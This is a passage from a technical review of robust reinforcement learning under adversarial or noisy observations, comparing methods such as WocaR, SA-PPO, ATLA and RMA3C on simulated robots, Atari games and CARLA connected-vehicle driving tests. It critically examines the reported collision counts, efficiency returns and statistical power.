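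In simulated intersections, the vehicle got stuck in 82% to 88% of episodes with fixed barriers, compared with 3% to 6% with the relaxed, adaptive versions. Part of this difference may come from tuning, since the barrier parameters were chosen to give the fewest violations, which favours caution. The adaptive versions still had collisions or broke traffic rules in 4.5% to 5.8% of ordinary episodes and in 7.9% to 8.8% of those with dense traffic. A safe control also may not exist within the vehicle's physical limits, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

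The greater weakness for a vehicle with false observations is that $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the policy's returns, not about other vehicles' positions. A false report that an intersection is clear can look like a true one. The critics may then give similar estimates, and the controller relaxes the barrier just when the CAV needs more distance.

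## Tests on simulated robots, video games and small multi-agent worlds

Most direct comparisons between robust and non-robust agents come from simulated robots and video games. Liang and colleagues tested worst-case Q-learning in these environments in 2022, and the CARLA study later adapted it to driving. Each episode takes little compute, so experimenters can train dozens of agents and attack each one in many ways.

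### How the standard test works

The experimenter trains an agent, freezes its policy and measures its average score with correct observations (the clean score) and with observations falsified by an attack (the attacked score). The score is the undiscounted sum of rewards in an episode.

The robots come from the physics simulator MuJoCo and earn most of their reward by moving forward. Hopper has one leg and observes 11 numbers, while the four-legged Ant observes 111. An attack may change each number by up to a fixed bound $\epsilon$, measured after the inputs are put on a common scale. If that scale gave each input a standard deviation of 1, and distances to other cars had a standard deviation of 20 metres, a bound of 0.15 would allow errors of up to 3 metres. The largest errors in the CARLA tests, about 11 metres, would need a bound of 0.55. In the Atari video games the agent observes pixels,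 and a bound of 1/255 lets the attack change each pixel by one brightness level.

The choice of attack matters a great deal. These are the common ones for robots:

- Random noise draws each error without regard to the policy.
- The maximal action difference attack looks for the observation that changes the policy's action most.
- The robust Sarsa attack trains a new Q-function for the frozen policy, then looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest value.
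- SA-RL trains an adversary by reinforcement learning and rewards it for every point the agent loses.
- PA-AD also learns by reinforcement learning and is usually stronger than SA-RL.

Liang and colleagues tested an ordinary PPO agent on the HalfCheetah robot. It scored 7,117 with correct observations and 5,486 with random noise. Three other attacks reduced the score to 1,836, 489 and −660, and PA-AD reduced it to −356. Testing with random noise alone would have made this agent seem fairly robust.

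Results also vary widely between training runs, so these papers usually train many agents with the same settings and report one from the middle of the ranking. The spread they report beside a score measures variation across that agent's episodes, not between training runs.

### Penalizing changes in the policy

The simplest robust method penalizes the policy for responding differently to a true state and to the observations near it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for three algorithms, and the PPO version is called SA-PPO. The penalty is the same as $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ in worst-case Q-learning if every state has the same weight. When a robot's policy outputs the mean of a normal distribution, the penalty grows with the square of the largest shift in that mean that a permitted observation error can cause.

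For a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the action with the highest Q-value, the method penalizes any permitted observation that lets another action overtake the best one. Let $a^*$ be the best action under the correct observation. The penalty for a state $s$ is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Once $a^*$ leads by at least the small margin $c$ for every permitted observation, the network gains nothing from a larger lead.

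When the policy is continuous, an ordinary gradient search for the worst observation gets stuck if it starts at the true state, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. The paper either adds noise to the search or minimizes an upper bound on the penalty, computed from bounds on the network's output.

Training the agent under attack, a more obvious approach, failed badly when Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried it with attacks guided by the agent's own critic. On Hopper, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 with correct observations. An agent attacked during half of its training steps scored 174, and one attacked at every step scored 6.

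The penalty worked much better. On Humanoid, a robot with 376 inputs, PPO scored 5,271 with correct observations and 884 under the strongest attack tried. Adding the penalty raised these scores to 6,624 and 6,074, perhaps because it made a difficult learning problem more stable.

The penalty doesn't keep a robot away from states where a small mistake makes it fall, and increasing the penalty doesn't solve this. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised its weight to 1.0 on Hopper in their next paper, the score without attacks fell to 1,436 and the score under attack was still lower than their new method's.

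### Training against a learned adversary

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the agent's observation, which the algorithm trims to fit the permitted bound. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Training alternates between updating the adversary with the agent fixed and updating the agent with the adversary fixed.

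This adversary plans ahead, unlike the earlier attacks. It treats the agent as part of its environment, so it doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

The paper uses a small grid world to show why the agent needs such an opponent. The agent has an exact table of values, so its failures can't come from neural network errors. The adversary can report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells, which is enough to make the ordinary optimal policy walk into traps repeatedly. A policy with memory, computed for this particular adversary, reaches the goal almost every time.

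Memory also helped on the robots, but mainly when combined with robust training. On the two-legged Walker2d, giving ordinary PPO a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier observations, raised its lowest score under attack only from 1,086 to 1,259. With ATLA, the same change raised it from 2,213 to 3,219. On Ant, ATLA with memory scored only 716 under attack. Adding a policy-change penalty raised the score to 3,765, compared with 2,511 for the penalty without an adversary.

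### Worst-case Q-learning against these rivals

Liang and colleagues compared their worst-case critic with both methods and with PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that trains against the PA-AD adversary. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the lowest average score under any of the five attacks.

| Method | HalfCheetah, $\epsilon=0.15$ | Hopper, $\epsilon=0.075$ | Walker2d, $\epsilon=0.05$ | Ant, $\epsilon=0.15$ |
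|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, non-robust | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA-PPO (penalty) | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR (worst-case critic) | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

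Under attack, the worst-case critic had the highest score on all four robots and kept between 57% and 71% of the score it had without an attack. Ordinary PPO kept at most 18%, and its score under attack was negative on two robots.

WocaR's lead over PA-ATLA was smaller, at 6% on Ant, where the two agents' scores overlap from episode to episode, and 56% on Hopper. On Hopper, PA-ATLA did almost as well as WocaR against PA-AD, the attack it had trained against, but much worse against SA-RL. An agent trained against one opponent may overfit to it. The worst-case critic has no opponent to overfit to, which may be its main practical advantage apart from speed.

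WocaR's lead over SA-PPO is harder to interpret. According to the implementation notes, WocaR used a recurrent network, while SA-PPO and ordinary PPO used networks without memory. Memory raised scores under attack in the ATLA experiments, so it may account for part of WocaR's lead. It can't explain the lead over ATLA, which also had memory. When Liang and colleagues removed the policy-change penalty from WocaR, it still did better than ATLA on Hopper, so the worst-case critic itself seems to help.

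None of these scores under attack is a guaranteed minimum, and newer attacks have lowered earlier scores. On Ant, SA-PPO scored 3,412 under robust Sarsa, the strongest attack in the 2020 paper. SA-RL then reduced its score to 2,511, and PA-AD reduced it to −1,296. ATLA scored 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD. WocaR withstood both attacks, but a better one could lower its scores too.

Training costs favoured the worst-case critic, though by less than the paper's text suggests:

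| Method | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3.0 hours, 2 million steps | 8.9 hours, 10 million steps |
| ATLA | 5.6 hours, 5 million steps | 12.8 hours, 10 million steps |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 hours, 5 million steps | 12.3 hours, 10 million steps |
| WocaR | 2.3 hours, 2 million steps | 8.7 hours, 7.5 million steps |

WocaR took less than half as long to train as PA-ATLA on Hopper and about 30% less time on Ant. (The paper's text gives four hours for Ant, but its table gives 8.7.) It was barely faster than SA-PPO on Ant. When PA-ATLA was trained for only as many steps as WocaR, its lowest score under attack on Ant dropped from 2,986 to 1,765, so the saving matters most where experience is hard to collect.

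The methods ranked similarly on the Atari games, but the protection was weaker. At a bound of 3/255, the DQN version of WocaR scored 754 under PA-AD in BankHeist, compared with 489 for the DQN version of the penalty and 102 for ordinary DQN. In RoadRunner it scored 8,239, more than the other methods but less than a fifth of its score of 44,156 without an attack. WocaR took about 18 hours to train, compared with 35 for the penalty.

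### Pessimism about the true state

Worst-case Q-learning trains a policy by asking which actions a false observation could cause. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, ask instead which true states could lie behind the observation the agent has just received. Their agent takes the action with the best worst case over those states:

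$$\pi(\hat s)=\arg\max_a\ \min_{s\in X(\hat s)}Q(s,a).$$

The set $X(\hat s)$ contains every state that could have produced $\hat s$, as in the robust barrier condition. At the intersection, an HDV might be present even when the observation is "clear", so the agent brakes. The agent does this calculation while driving, so it needs its Q-network and an error bound at run time, whereas WocaR doesn't need its critic after training.

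On its own, this rule is very cautious, because the worst state it considers may be up to twice the error bound away from the true one. The agent therefore uses what it remembers to narrow the set of possible states. Suppose an HDV is known to approach at 10 metres per second, and reports of its distance may be wrong by up to 10 metres. A first report of 40 metres puts it between 30 and 50 metres away, so one second later it must be between 20 and 40. If the second report is also 40 metres, the HDV must again be between 30 and 50 metres away, and the two ranges overlap only from 30 to 40.

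Memory helps less against a persistent bias. If both reports overstate the distance by 10 metres, the second report is 30 metres and the range stays at 20 to 40. The false reports are consistent with a car moving normally, so the agent has no reason to reject them, even with memory. It can still act safely by preparing for a car at 20 metres, but it never learns that the car is actually at that distance.

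Exact sets take too much computation when there are many inputs, so the method trains a recurrent network to output a few plausible true states. For video games, it uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to turn the attacked picture into several clean ones.

The method has weaker theoretical support than the worst-case critic. Its values may never converge during training, because the policy and the simulated attack both change whenever the values do. Sun and Zheng bound the resulting loss, but with $\gamma=0.99$ their bound multiplies the effect of the error by 19,900 and also grows with the number of states, so it offers no useful guarantee for driving.

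### When a false observation looks normal

Sun and Zheng tested WocaR in a continuous grid world, where it did very badly. The agent moves towards gold and has to avoid a bomb, while errors change its reported position.

| Method | No attack | Gradient attack, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Gradient attack, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, non-robust | 156.5 | 128 | −53 |
| SA-DQN (penalty) | 20.8 | 46 | −100 |
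| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 |
| Pessimistic Q-learning with beliefs | 163 | 165 | 176 |

WocaR did worse than ordinary DQN even with correct observations. At each error bound, it got the same score under all three attacks in the study, as one would expect from a policy that has stopped responding to its observations. Such a policy is robust only in the narrow sense that attacks don't change its behaviour, since it fails to find the gold with or without them.

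The paper suggests that WocaR failed here because it learns its actions from true states but has to act on false ones, and because the bounds it computes on the network's output may be too loose. The paper also notes that small pixel errors in a video game produce a picture that could never occur in the game, whereas a false position in the grid world is usually a valid one. A false position for another car is usually valid too, so in this respect the small test is closer to driving than the robots and games on which WocaR did well.

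This is still a single test by the developers of a rival method, with ten episodes per score. The scores vary so much between episodes that the difference between −53 and −63 isn't meaningful. The difference of about 220 points with correct observations is too large to be due to chance, although better settings for WocaR might have reduced it.

A similar failure occurred in video games at a bound of 15/255, five times the largest in Liang and colleagues' tests. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, WocaR scored −21 under all three attacks. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it scored 21.6 under each attack because it had learned to walk forward regardless of what it observed.

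The pessimistic agent scored at least 18 in Pong and at least 28 in Freeway under the same attacks, and over 100 in the grid world at the larger bound. The observations therefore still contained enough information to play well. WocaR scored low because it failed to use that information, not because the attacks were too strong for any agent.

Most of this success came from recovering the true state. In Pong, the diffusion model with an ordinary DQN policy scored 18.8, and adding pessimism raised this only to 19.3. In the grid world, pessimism and the belief both mattered. Together they scored 176, compared with −71 for pessimism alone and 45.7 for the belief alone. The diffusion model would do little for a CAV that receives false positions, because there is no visible noise to remove. The belief formed from earlier observations is more relevant, but none of the attacks was designed to manipulate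 it, and Sun and Zheng leave that as an open problem.

Worst-case training already prepares a memoryless policy for errors that persist over time, such as a constant offset, provided the bound is large enough to include them. No sequence of errors within the bound can harm such a policy more than the best adversary that chooses afresh in each state. A good score under random noise does not give the same assurance.

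### Several agents with false observations

Han and colleagues extended the learned adversary to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, robust multi-agent adversarial actor-critic (RMA3C), gives each agent a policy network, a critic and its own adversary network. During training, the critic takes the true state and all agents' actions as input. Each update adjusts the policies to raise the return and the adversaries to lower it. Training is meant to find the robust agent policy, which has the highest worst-case value averaged over starting states.

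The tests use small two-dimensional worlds with agents and landmarks. In cooperative navigation, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding, so an agent that misjudges where the others are may head for a landmark already taken. The baselines are MAPPO, an older algorithm, MADDPG, and M3DDPG, a variant that trains each agent to handle the worst behaviour of the others. None of the three was designed to handle observation errors. The scores for the two cooperative tasks are below. Values closer to zero are better.

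| Method | Navigation: no errors | Random | Adversarial | Exchange target: no errors | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.6 | −487.7 | −537.6 | −45.8 | −55.8 | −71.7 |
| M3DDPG | −390.9 | −479.0 | −515.9 | −39.6 | −54.4 | −70.7 |
| MAPPO | −381.7 | −523.8 | −572.4 | −37.6 | −86.5 | −109.3 |
| RMA3C | not given | −390.2 | −400.8 | not given | −46.2 | −50.2 |

In both tasks, MAPPO scored highest when there were no errors and lowest when there were. This matters for driving because the CARLA method builds on MAPPO. M3DDPG prepares for badly behaved teammates, but this gave little protection against false observations.

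The paper's headline gains of 46.56% under random errors and 54.02% under adversarial ones compare RMA3C with MAPPO in the exchange-target task, where MAPPO did worst. Against the best baseline in that task, the gains are 15% and 29%. In cooperative navigation they are 19% and 22%. Percentages are also a poor measure here because the scores are negative, and adding a constant to every reward would change the percentages without changing the agents' behaviour.

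Han and colleagues describe training the baselines with the same kinds of error as in the tests, so the comparison is not quite one between robust and non-robust training. For the adversarial tests, they took the adversaries from the end of RMA3C's training and kept them fixed. The baselines therefore learned against an adversary that never adapted to them, while RMA3C learned against one that did. On this reading, RMA3C's advantage came from that adaptation, and adding errors to the training data was not enough by itself.

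A stricter test would train a new adversary against each finished policy, as in the robot experiments. The adversaries here were trained against RMA3C's policy, so they may not be the most harmful to MAPPO. They may not be the most harmful to RMA3C either, since its policy has already learned to cope with them. A stricter test could lower all the scores in the adversarial columns further.

The results also held with four and six agents in cooperative navigation, and RMA3C performed best in two tasks with opposing agents. But RMA3C has no worst-case critic, so these tests support robust multi-agent training in general but not the specific method used in CARLA. The related actor-critic algorithm of He and colleagues is designed to find a robust equilibrium between agents and adversaries, which may not exist for the reasons given earlier.

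### The cost when observations are correct

Robust training can make an agent worse in ordinary conditions, which is a common objection to it. In Liang and colleagues' robot tests, the worst-case critic lowered the score in ordinary conditions by 15% on HalfCheetah, 7% on Walker2d and 2% on Ant, but raised it by 14% on Hopper. The effects of the policy-change penalty alone varied more. It lowered the score by 49% on HalfCheetah and 25% on Ant, made no difference on Walker2d and raised the score by 17% on Hopper. In the Atari games, the worst-case critic lowered the score by between 0% and 8%.

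Whether WocaR is a better choice than ordinary PPO depends on how often the observations are wrong. On HalfCheetah, WocaR scores 1,085 points less than PPO in episodes without an attack and 6,025 more under SA-RL, the attack that lowers PPO's score most. WocaR therefore has the higher average score only if more than about 15% of episodes contain that attack.

However, most sensors are noisy all the time, and under constant random noise WocaR outscored PPO on every robot. WocaR scored 5,969 on HalfCheetah and 3,633 on Hopper, compared with 5,486 and 2,101 for PPO. For such sensors, the score without noise isn't the relevant baseline, because the agent never sees a clean observation.

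Designers can choose how much normal performance to trade for robustness by changing the weight on the worst-case value. When Liang and colleagues trained agents with larger weights, the agents scored higher under attack but lower without it. Agents trained with weights near zero behaved much like ordinary PPO agents and were just as easy to mislead.

Memory may further reduce the performance lost to pessimism. In the grid world, the pessimistic agent with a belief did slightly better than DQN with correct observations, although the difference is within the noise. In Pong it lost about one point out of 21, and Sun and Zheng acknowledge a small loss in the games when attacks are weak or absent. They suspect that no fixed policy is best against every kind of attack and suggest adapting the policy to the attack it faces.

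Training can't recover all the reward lost to uncertain observations. In the two-player game of He and colleagues, even the exact robust equilibrium yields only half the reward that players can get with correct observations. A robot that runs a little lower to keep its balance loses far less. The size of the loss depends on how often states that need different actions look alike, and the standard robot tasks, with small errors and no other traffic, may contain few such states.

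## Robust against non-robust training in the CARLA driving simulator

The robots and video games of the previous section contain no traffic, so they say little about a vehicle that misjudges where other cars are. Three experiments in the driving simulator CARLA test this directly. Each compares MAPPO policies trained with and without the worst-case critic, and each uses 200 episodes for training and 50 for every test. All three come from overlapping groups of researchers and differ mainly in the safety controller:

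- In 2023, Zhang and colleagues put the same robust safety shield behind both policies.
- In a 2024 version, they replaced the shield with model predictive control (MPC).
- In 2025, Smith and colleagues compared the policies without a shield, in a system where messages from other vehicles arrive late.

The policies in the first two experiments trained only on correct observations, while those of Smith and colleagues also trained with delays.

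### Traffic and errors in the tests

At the intersection in the 2024 version, three CAVs cross while two HDVs enter from opposite sides at about 10 metres per second. A CAV can hit an HDV or be hit by one from the side, so stopping in the middle of the intersection isn't safe. On the highway, three CAVs start behind three HDVs. The HDVs keep their lanes at 7 to 9 metres per second, except for one that brakes suddenly. The CAVs try to reach their destination at the speed limit.

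In the 2024 version, one HDV behaves this way in both training and testing. In the 2023 version, the HDVs drive differently in testing than in training.

Both versions use random errors and the persistent offsets described earlier, which affect either all vehicles for part of an episode or chosen vehicles throughout. The sizes changed between versions:

| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
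| Random position error | up to 2 m | up to 3 m |
| Largest persistent position offset | about 11 m | 5.5 m |
| Largest persistent speed offset | about 5.5 m/s | 5.5 m/s |

The 2023 paper gives the range for the large offset as −9 to 11 metres, which is probably a misprint. If offsets were drawn evenly from that range, a fifth of them would be less than 2 metres in either direction, no worse than the random noise. The 2024 version uses offsets between 4 and 5 in size, either positive or negative, so the 2023 range was probably meant to be 9 to 11 metres in either direction. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between the two ranges, and the printed one would make the test much easier.

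The smaller offsets used in 2024 can still make a collision course look safe. In the earlier example, a CAV and an HDV would both reach the crossing point in two seconds. If position and speed are both offset by −4.5, the HDV seems to be about 4.5 seconds away, and if both are offset by +4.5, it seems to be 1.1 seconds away. In both cases, the CAV appears to have room to keep going.

### Fewer collisions behind the same shield

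The 2023 experiment gives the best evidence for worst-case training in traffic. In three tests with false observations at the intersection, the robust policy, trained with a worst-case critic, finished 84%, 86% and 88% of its episodes without a collision. The ordinary MAPPO policy, with the same robust shield, finished 68%, 64% and 74%. In total, the robust policy avoided collisions in 129 of 150 episodes and the ordinary one in 103.

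The gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the test episodes. If the two policies had the same true collision rate, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 27 percentage points. The individual tests provide weaker evidence, and only the one with 86% against 64% would be significant at the usual 5% level on its own.

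The gap of 17 points doesn't show whether the critic protected the vehicles from observation errors, unfamiliar drivers, or both, because all three tests combined false observations with HDVs that drove differently than in training. Suppose the ordinary policy had learned to slip through small gaps because the HDVs in training always left them open. It would then crash more often when the HDVs changed their behaviour, even if it saw them all correctly. A policy that avoids states where one wrong action leads to disaster would do better in this case too.

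The shield's formal guarantee evidently didn't hold in these tests, since even the robust policy crashed in 14% of episodes. Possible reasons include offsets larger than the shield's error bound, HDVs that break its assumptions about other drivers, and collisions that no action by the CAV could have prevented. Some crashes may have been due to a bad manoeuvre by the policy, and others to the shield failing to stop one. Both policies had the same shield, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show which of these causes led to the crashes.

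### No collisions with model predictive control

The 2024 version removes the change in HDV behaviour and adds tests without observation errors. It compares the full method, called Safe-RMM, with Safe-MM, which has the same MPC but no worst-case critic. There are three other baselines:

- a learned planner with a PID controller and a safety shield (a PID controller steers by correcting the difference between the desired and the actual motion)
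- a learned planner with a PID controller and no shield
- a rule-based planner with robust MPC, tested only at the intersection

Each cell gives the number of collisions in 50 episodes, then the efficiency return, which is the discounted reward for speed and progress without any safety penalties. These are the results at the intersection:

| Method | No errors | Random errors | Offsets, chosen vehicles | Offsets, all vehicles |
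|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with worst-case critic | 0 / 162.9 | 0 / 161.4 | 0 / 162.2 | 0 / 161.8 |
| MPC, non-robust | 0 / 157.9 | 0 / 155.7 | 0 / 155.9 | 0 / 155.7 |
| PID with shield | 3 / 65.7 | 2 / 60.6 | 0 / 66.2 | 2 / 67.7 |
| PID without shield | 33 / 148.4 | 41 / 149.1 | 36 / 145.9 | 30 / 139.0 |
| Rules with MPC | 2 / 120.9 | 1 / 113.9 | 3 / 105.5 | 2 / 112.3 |

And on the highway:

| Method | No errors | Random errors | Offsets, chosen vehicles | Offsets, all vehicles |
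|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with worst-case critic | 0 / 162.0 | 0 / 169.4 | 0 / 166.4 | 0 / 161.8 |
| MPC, non-robust | 0 / 161.3 | 0 / 168.7 | 0 / 168.7 | 0 / 163.0 |
| PID with shield | 0 / 56.8 | 2 / 55.8 | 1 / 60.7 | 2 / 58.4 |
| PID without shield | 35 / 74.1 | 34 / 74.5 | 38 / 73.8 | 38 / 74.5 |

Neither the robust nor the non-robust MPC policy had a collision in 400 episodes, so the tests can't show whether the worst-case critic makes a vehicle safer.

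The tests seem to have become easier after 2023, so MPC may not be the only reason that year's collisions disappeared. In 2024, the PID controller with a shield crashed in only 7 of 200 intersection episodes (3.5%). Its shield comes from *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Challenging Scenarios* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2022) and assumes accurate observations. A year earlier, policies with a shield built to tolerate errors had crashed in 14% and 31% of episodes. The smaller position offsets and more familiar HDVs probably explain some of the difference. The older method also drove very cautiously, with less than half the efficiency return of the MPC policies, which may explain some of it too.

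### A small gain in efficiency, mostly without errors

At the intersection, the worst-case critic raised the efficiency return by 3.2% when every observation was correct and by up to 4.0% when some were false. The robust policy was 5.0 points ahead without observation errors and 5.7 to 6.3 points ahead with them, so most of its advantage was present even without errors.

A better measure of robustness is how much return each policy loses when errors are added. The robust policy lost between 0.4% and 0.9% of its return, and the non-robust policy lost between 1.3% and 1.4%. The robust policy lost less in all three tests, but by only about one point out of 160. Return also isn't travel time, so a 1% loss doesn't mean the trip took 1% longer.

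The most surprising result is that ordinary, non-robust MAPPO kept at least 98.6% of its return at this intersection. On the simulated robots, ordinary PPO kept at most 18% of its score under the strongest attack. One reason for the difference may be that the MAPPO policy only picks a manoeuvre, and MPC then computes the details. Another may be that the errors were random rather than adversarial. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* that errors injected at random or by hand mostly have a negligible effect on a learned policy. Their point is about training, where such errors fail to prepare a policy for the dangerous ones, but it applies equally to tests.

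A critic that accounts for possible observation errors helps even when there are none. Zhang and colleagues point out that the HDVs' starting positions and speeds also vary at random. At the intersection, a slight change in either may require a completely different plan, such as yielding instead of passing ahead of the HDV. They argue that the robust policy handles these critical moments better because it takes the worst case into account.

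This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The critic's worst case concerns false observations, not unusual starting positions, so any benefit in the second case would be a side effect. The extra critic and the penalty on policy changes might also make training more stable, as the penalty seems to have done for the Humanoid robot. (The paper describes the non-robust policy as trained without the worst-case critic but doesn't say whether it kept the penalty.) Or one training run may have gone slightly better by chance.

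### Why the gain disappeared on the highway

On the highway, the robust policy was 0.7 points ahead of the non-robust one both without errors and with random errors, but 2.3 and 1.2 points behind with the two kinds of offset. If worst-case training helped mainly against false observations, the robust policy should have been ahead in the harder tests with offsets, but it was behind.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to caution. A highway has fewer moments when one decision leads to a crash, so a policy that prepares for the worst case may pass up faster actions that carry little risk. This fits the trade-off between average and worst-case performance and would explain why the critic brought no consistent gain. But caution should also lower the return when there are no errors, and the robust policy's return was slightly higher in that case.

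The differences of 1 or 2 points between the policies on the highway may be due to chance. With random errors, both policies scored 7.4 points higher than they did without any errors. False observations are unlikely to improve driving by that much, so the rise probably reflects faster traffic or easier starting positions in that set of episodes. If ordinary variation between tests can move a score by 7 points, it could also produce the much smaller differences between the policies. The paper doesn't report how much returns varied between episodes, so we can't confirm this. At the intersection, each policy's scores stayed within about 2 points across all four tests, so the gap of 5 to 6 points there seems more likely to reflect a real difference.

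### How much the controller matters

The choice of controller made a far larger difference than the worst-case critic. In the intersection test without errors, the non-robust policy with MPC had a return of 157.9 and no collisions, while the policy with a PID controller and a shield had a return of 65.7 and three collisions. These returns differed by 92 points, compared with 5 points between policies with and without the worst-case critic. On the highway, the corresponding differences were 104.5 and 0.7.

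Without a shield, the PID version crashed in 285 of 400 episodes, or 71%. Observation errors explain few of these crashes, so the vehicle's basic driving needs to improve before its robustness to those errors does. At the intersection, it crashed in 33 of 50 episodes with correct observations and in an average of about 36 with errors. On the highway, the figures were 35 and about 37.

The baseline without a shield may have been at a disadvantage, though. Zhang and colleagues don't list it among the three models they trained, so they may have taken a policy trained with the shield and then removed the shield. Such a policy would have learned to drive while the shield prevented its worst mistakes, so its crash rate would be weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve without one.

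The efficiency return leaves out collision penalties, so it can only rank methods that are about equally safe. At the intersection, the vehicle without a shield crashed in 33 episodes of the test without errors, yet its return of 148.4 was only 6% below that of the non-robust policy with MPC. As far as the tests show, the two MPC policies are about equally safe, so their returns can be compared.

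The rule-based planner's results show that robust MPC alone doesn't prevent every collision. The planner crashed in 8 of 200 episodes, including two with correct observations. False observations also reduced its return by between 6% and 13%, a much larger loss than for either learned policy. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their view that rule-based planners are generally less robust than learned ones. One planner is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since its rule comes from work on merging, where vehicles from different roads join one stream, rather than on intersections where drivers run the red light.

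No method in the 2024 tests pairs the worst-case critic with the PID controller and shield, so it isn't possible to see whether the critic would matter more with a weaker controller. The 2023 results suggest it might, since the critic was associated with far fewer collisions there.

Miao and Han (2025) restate the 2024 results, rather than replicate them, in the project's final report to the U.S. Department of Transportation, *5G-enabled Safe and Robust Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for CAV Coordination*. They conclude that the method provides the best safety and efficiency of those evaluated. However, it tied with the non-robust policy on safety, and it was the most efficient at the intersection but not in every highway test.

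### Almost as many collisions without a shield

Smith and colleagues provide the only direct comparison without a safety controller, in a simulated highway scenario. Their results over 50 test episodes, with the paper's own labels, were:

| Label | Description in the paper | Collisions | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSR-RSMARL | shield and communication | 0 | 129.52 |
| Robust MARL | shield and no communication delay | 28 | 60.65 |
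| RSR-MARL | no shield | 42 | 28.84 |
| Non-Robust RSR-MARL | non-robust, no shield, with communication delay | 45 | 25.26 |

The last two rows compare the robust policy with a non-robust one. The robust policy had three fewer collisions, a difference that chance could easily produce. If each collision happened in a separate episode, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points in favour of the non-robust policy to 19 in favour of the robust one. Neither policy, even the one with worst-case training, was fit to drive without a shield.

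Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the critic. The description of the non-robust policy mentions a communication delay, but that of the robust policy doesn't, so perhaps only the non-robust policy received late messages.

In the second row, a vehicle described as having a shield and "no communication delay" had 28 collisions, while another vehicle with a shield had none. The description may be a slip for "no communication", because according to the accompanying text, the shield alone reduced collisions and the shield with communication eliminated them. If so, the row is evidence about the value of shared data but not about worst-case training.

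The paper also describes the efficiency return inconsistently. In the main text, it covers only speed and progress, with collision penalties kept separate, but in the note under the results, it includes a collision penalty. Removing the shield lowered the return from 129.52 to 28.84, which fits either description because the drop could come from a penalty or from crashed vehicles that stop making progress. In the 2024 tests, by contrast, the PID vehicle had a higher return without its shield, so the two studies' returns aren't comparable.

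The reward may partly explain why the unshielded policies crashed so often. The paper describes a reward for staying close to a reference speed of 3.6 km/h, about walking pace, but the reward in its formula keeps increasing with speed. With the listed coefficients, each additional 3.6 km/h adds 0.6 to the reward at every step, twice the penalty of 0.3 that applies when the vehicle has no safe action. Training on this reward strongly favors driving fast and relying on the shield to prevent crashes.

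An additional test in the appendix adds random noise to all vehicle observations. The policy tested, MARL-DR, had 10 collisions in 50 episodes and a return of 95.07. DR stands for domain randomization, which means varying the simulator at random during training so that a policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality. The test can't serve as evidence for or against worst-case training, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the shield was active and doesn't give the size of the noise or a non-robust policy's result under the same noise. If MARL-DR had no shield and was trained with noise, then training with noise worked much better than the worst-case critic, which had 42 collisions.

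### What 50 episodes can show

In the 2024 results, each count of zero collisions in 50 episodes is consistent with a true collision rate of nearly 6%, since a vehicle that crashes in 5.8% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 50 without a crash ($0.942^{50}\approx0.05$). Pooling all 400 episodes lowers the upper limit on the rate to about 0.75%, or one crash in 134 episodes, but this is an average over two roads and four error settings. The scenarios are also deliberately dangerous, so the figure isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving.

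To show with the same confidence that its collision rate is below 1%, a policy would have to complete about 300 episodes of one kind without a collision. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Comparing two safe policies takes even more episodes. For a difference as large as the one in 2023, about 90 episodes per policy give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the two MPC policies had true collision rates of 1% and 2%, the same chance would require about 2,300 episodes per policy.

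All these calculations treat each policy as fixed, and more test episodes can't show whether training again would produce an equally good policy. As with the simulated robots, results can vary widely between training runs, so researchers usually repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. None of the three studies reports results from several seeds. In the 2024 version, each method's results on a given road appear to come from a single trained model.

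Having only one training run per method weakens even the strong result from 2023. Suppose that each method's collision-free rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Even if the methods were equally good on average, a gap of 17 points or more would appear in about one comparison out of five. The true variation might be much smaller, but it can't be estimated from one run per method.

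Short training probably makes the problem worse. The 2025 study used 200 episodes of 400 steps, or 80,000 time steps in total (240,000 if each of the three CAVs is counted separately). The worst-case method used 2 million training steps on the Hopper robot, a task with no traffic. If a policy is still improving when training stops, its final score may depend largely on when that happens.

### A test that would isolate observation errors

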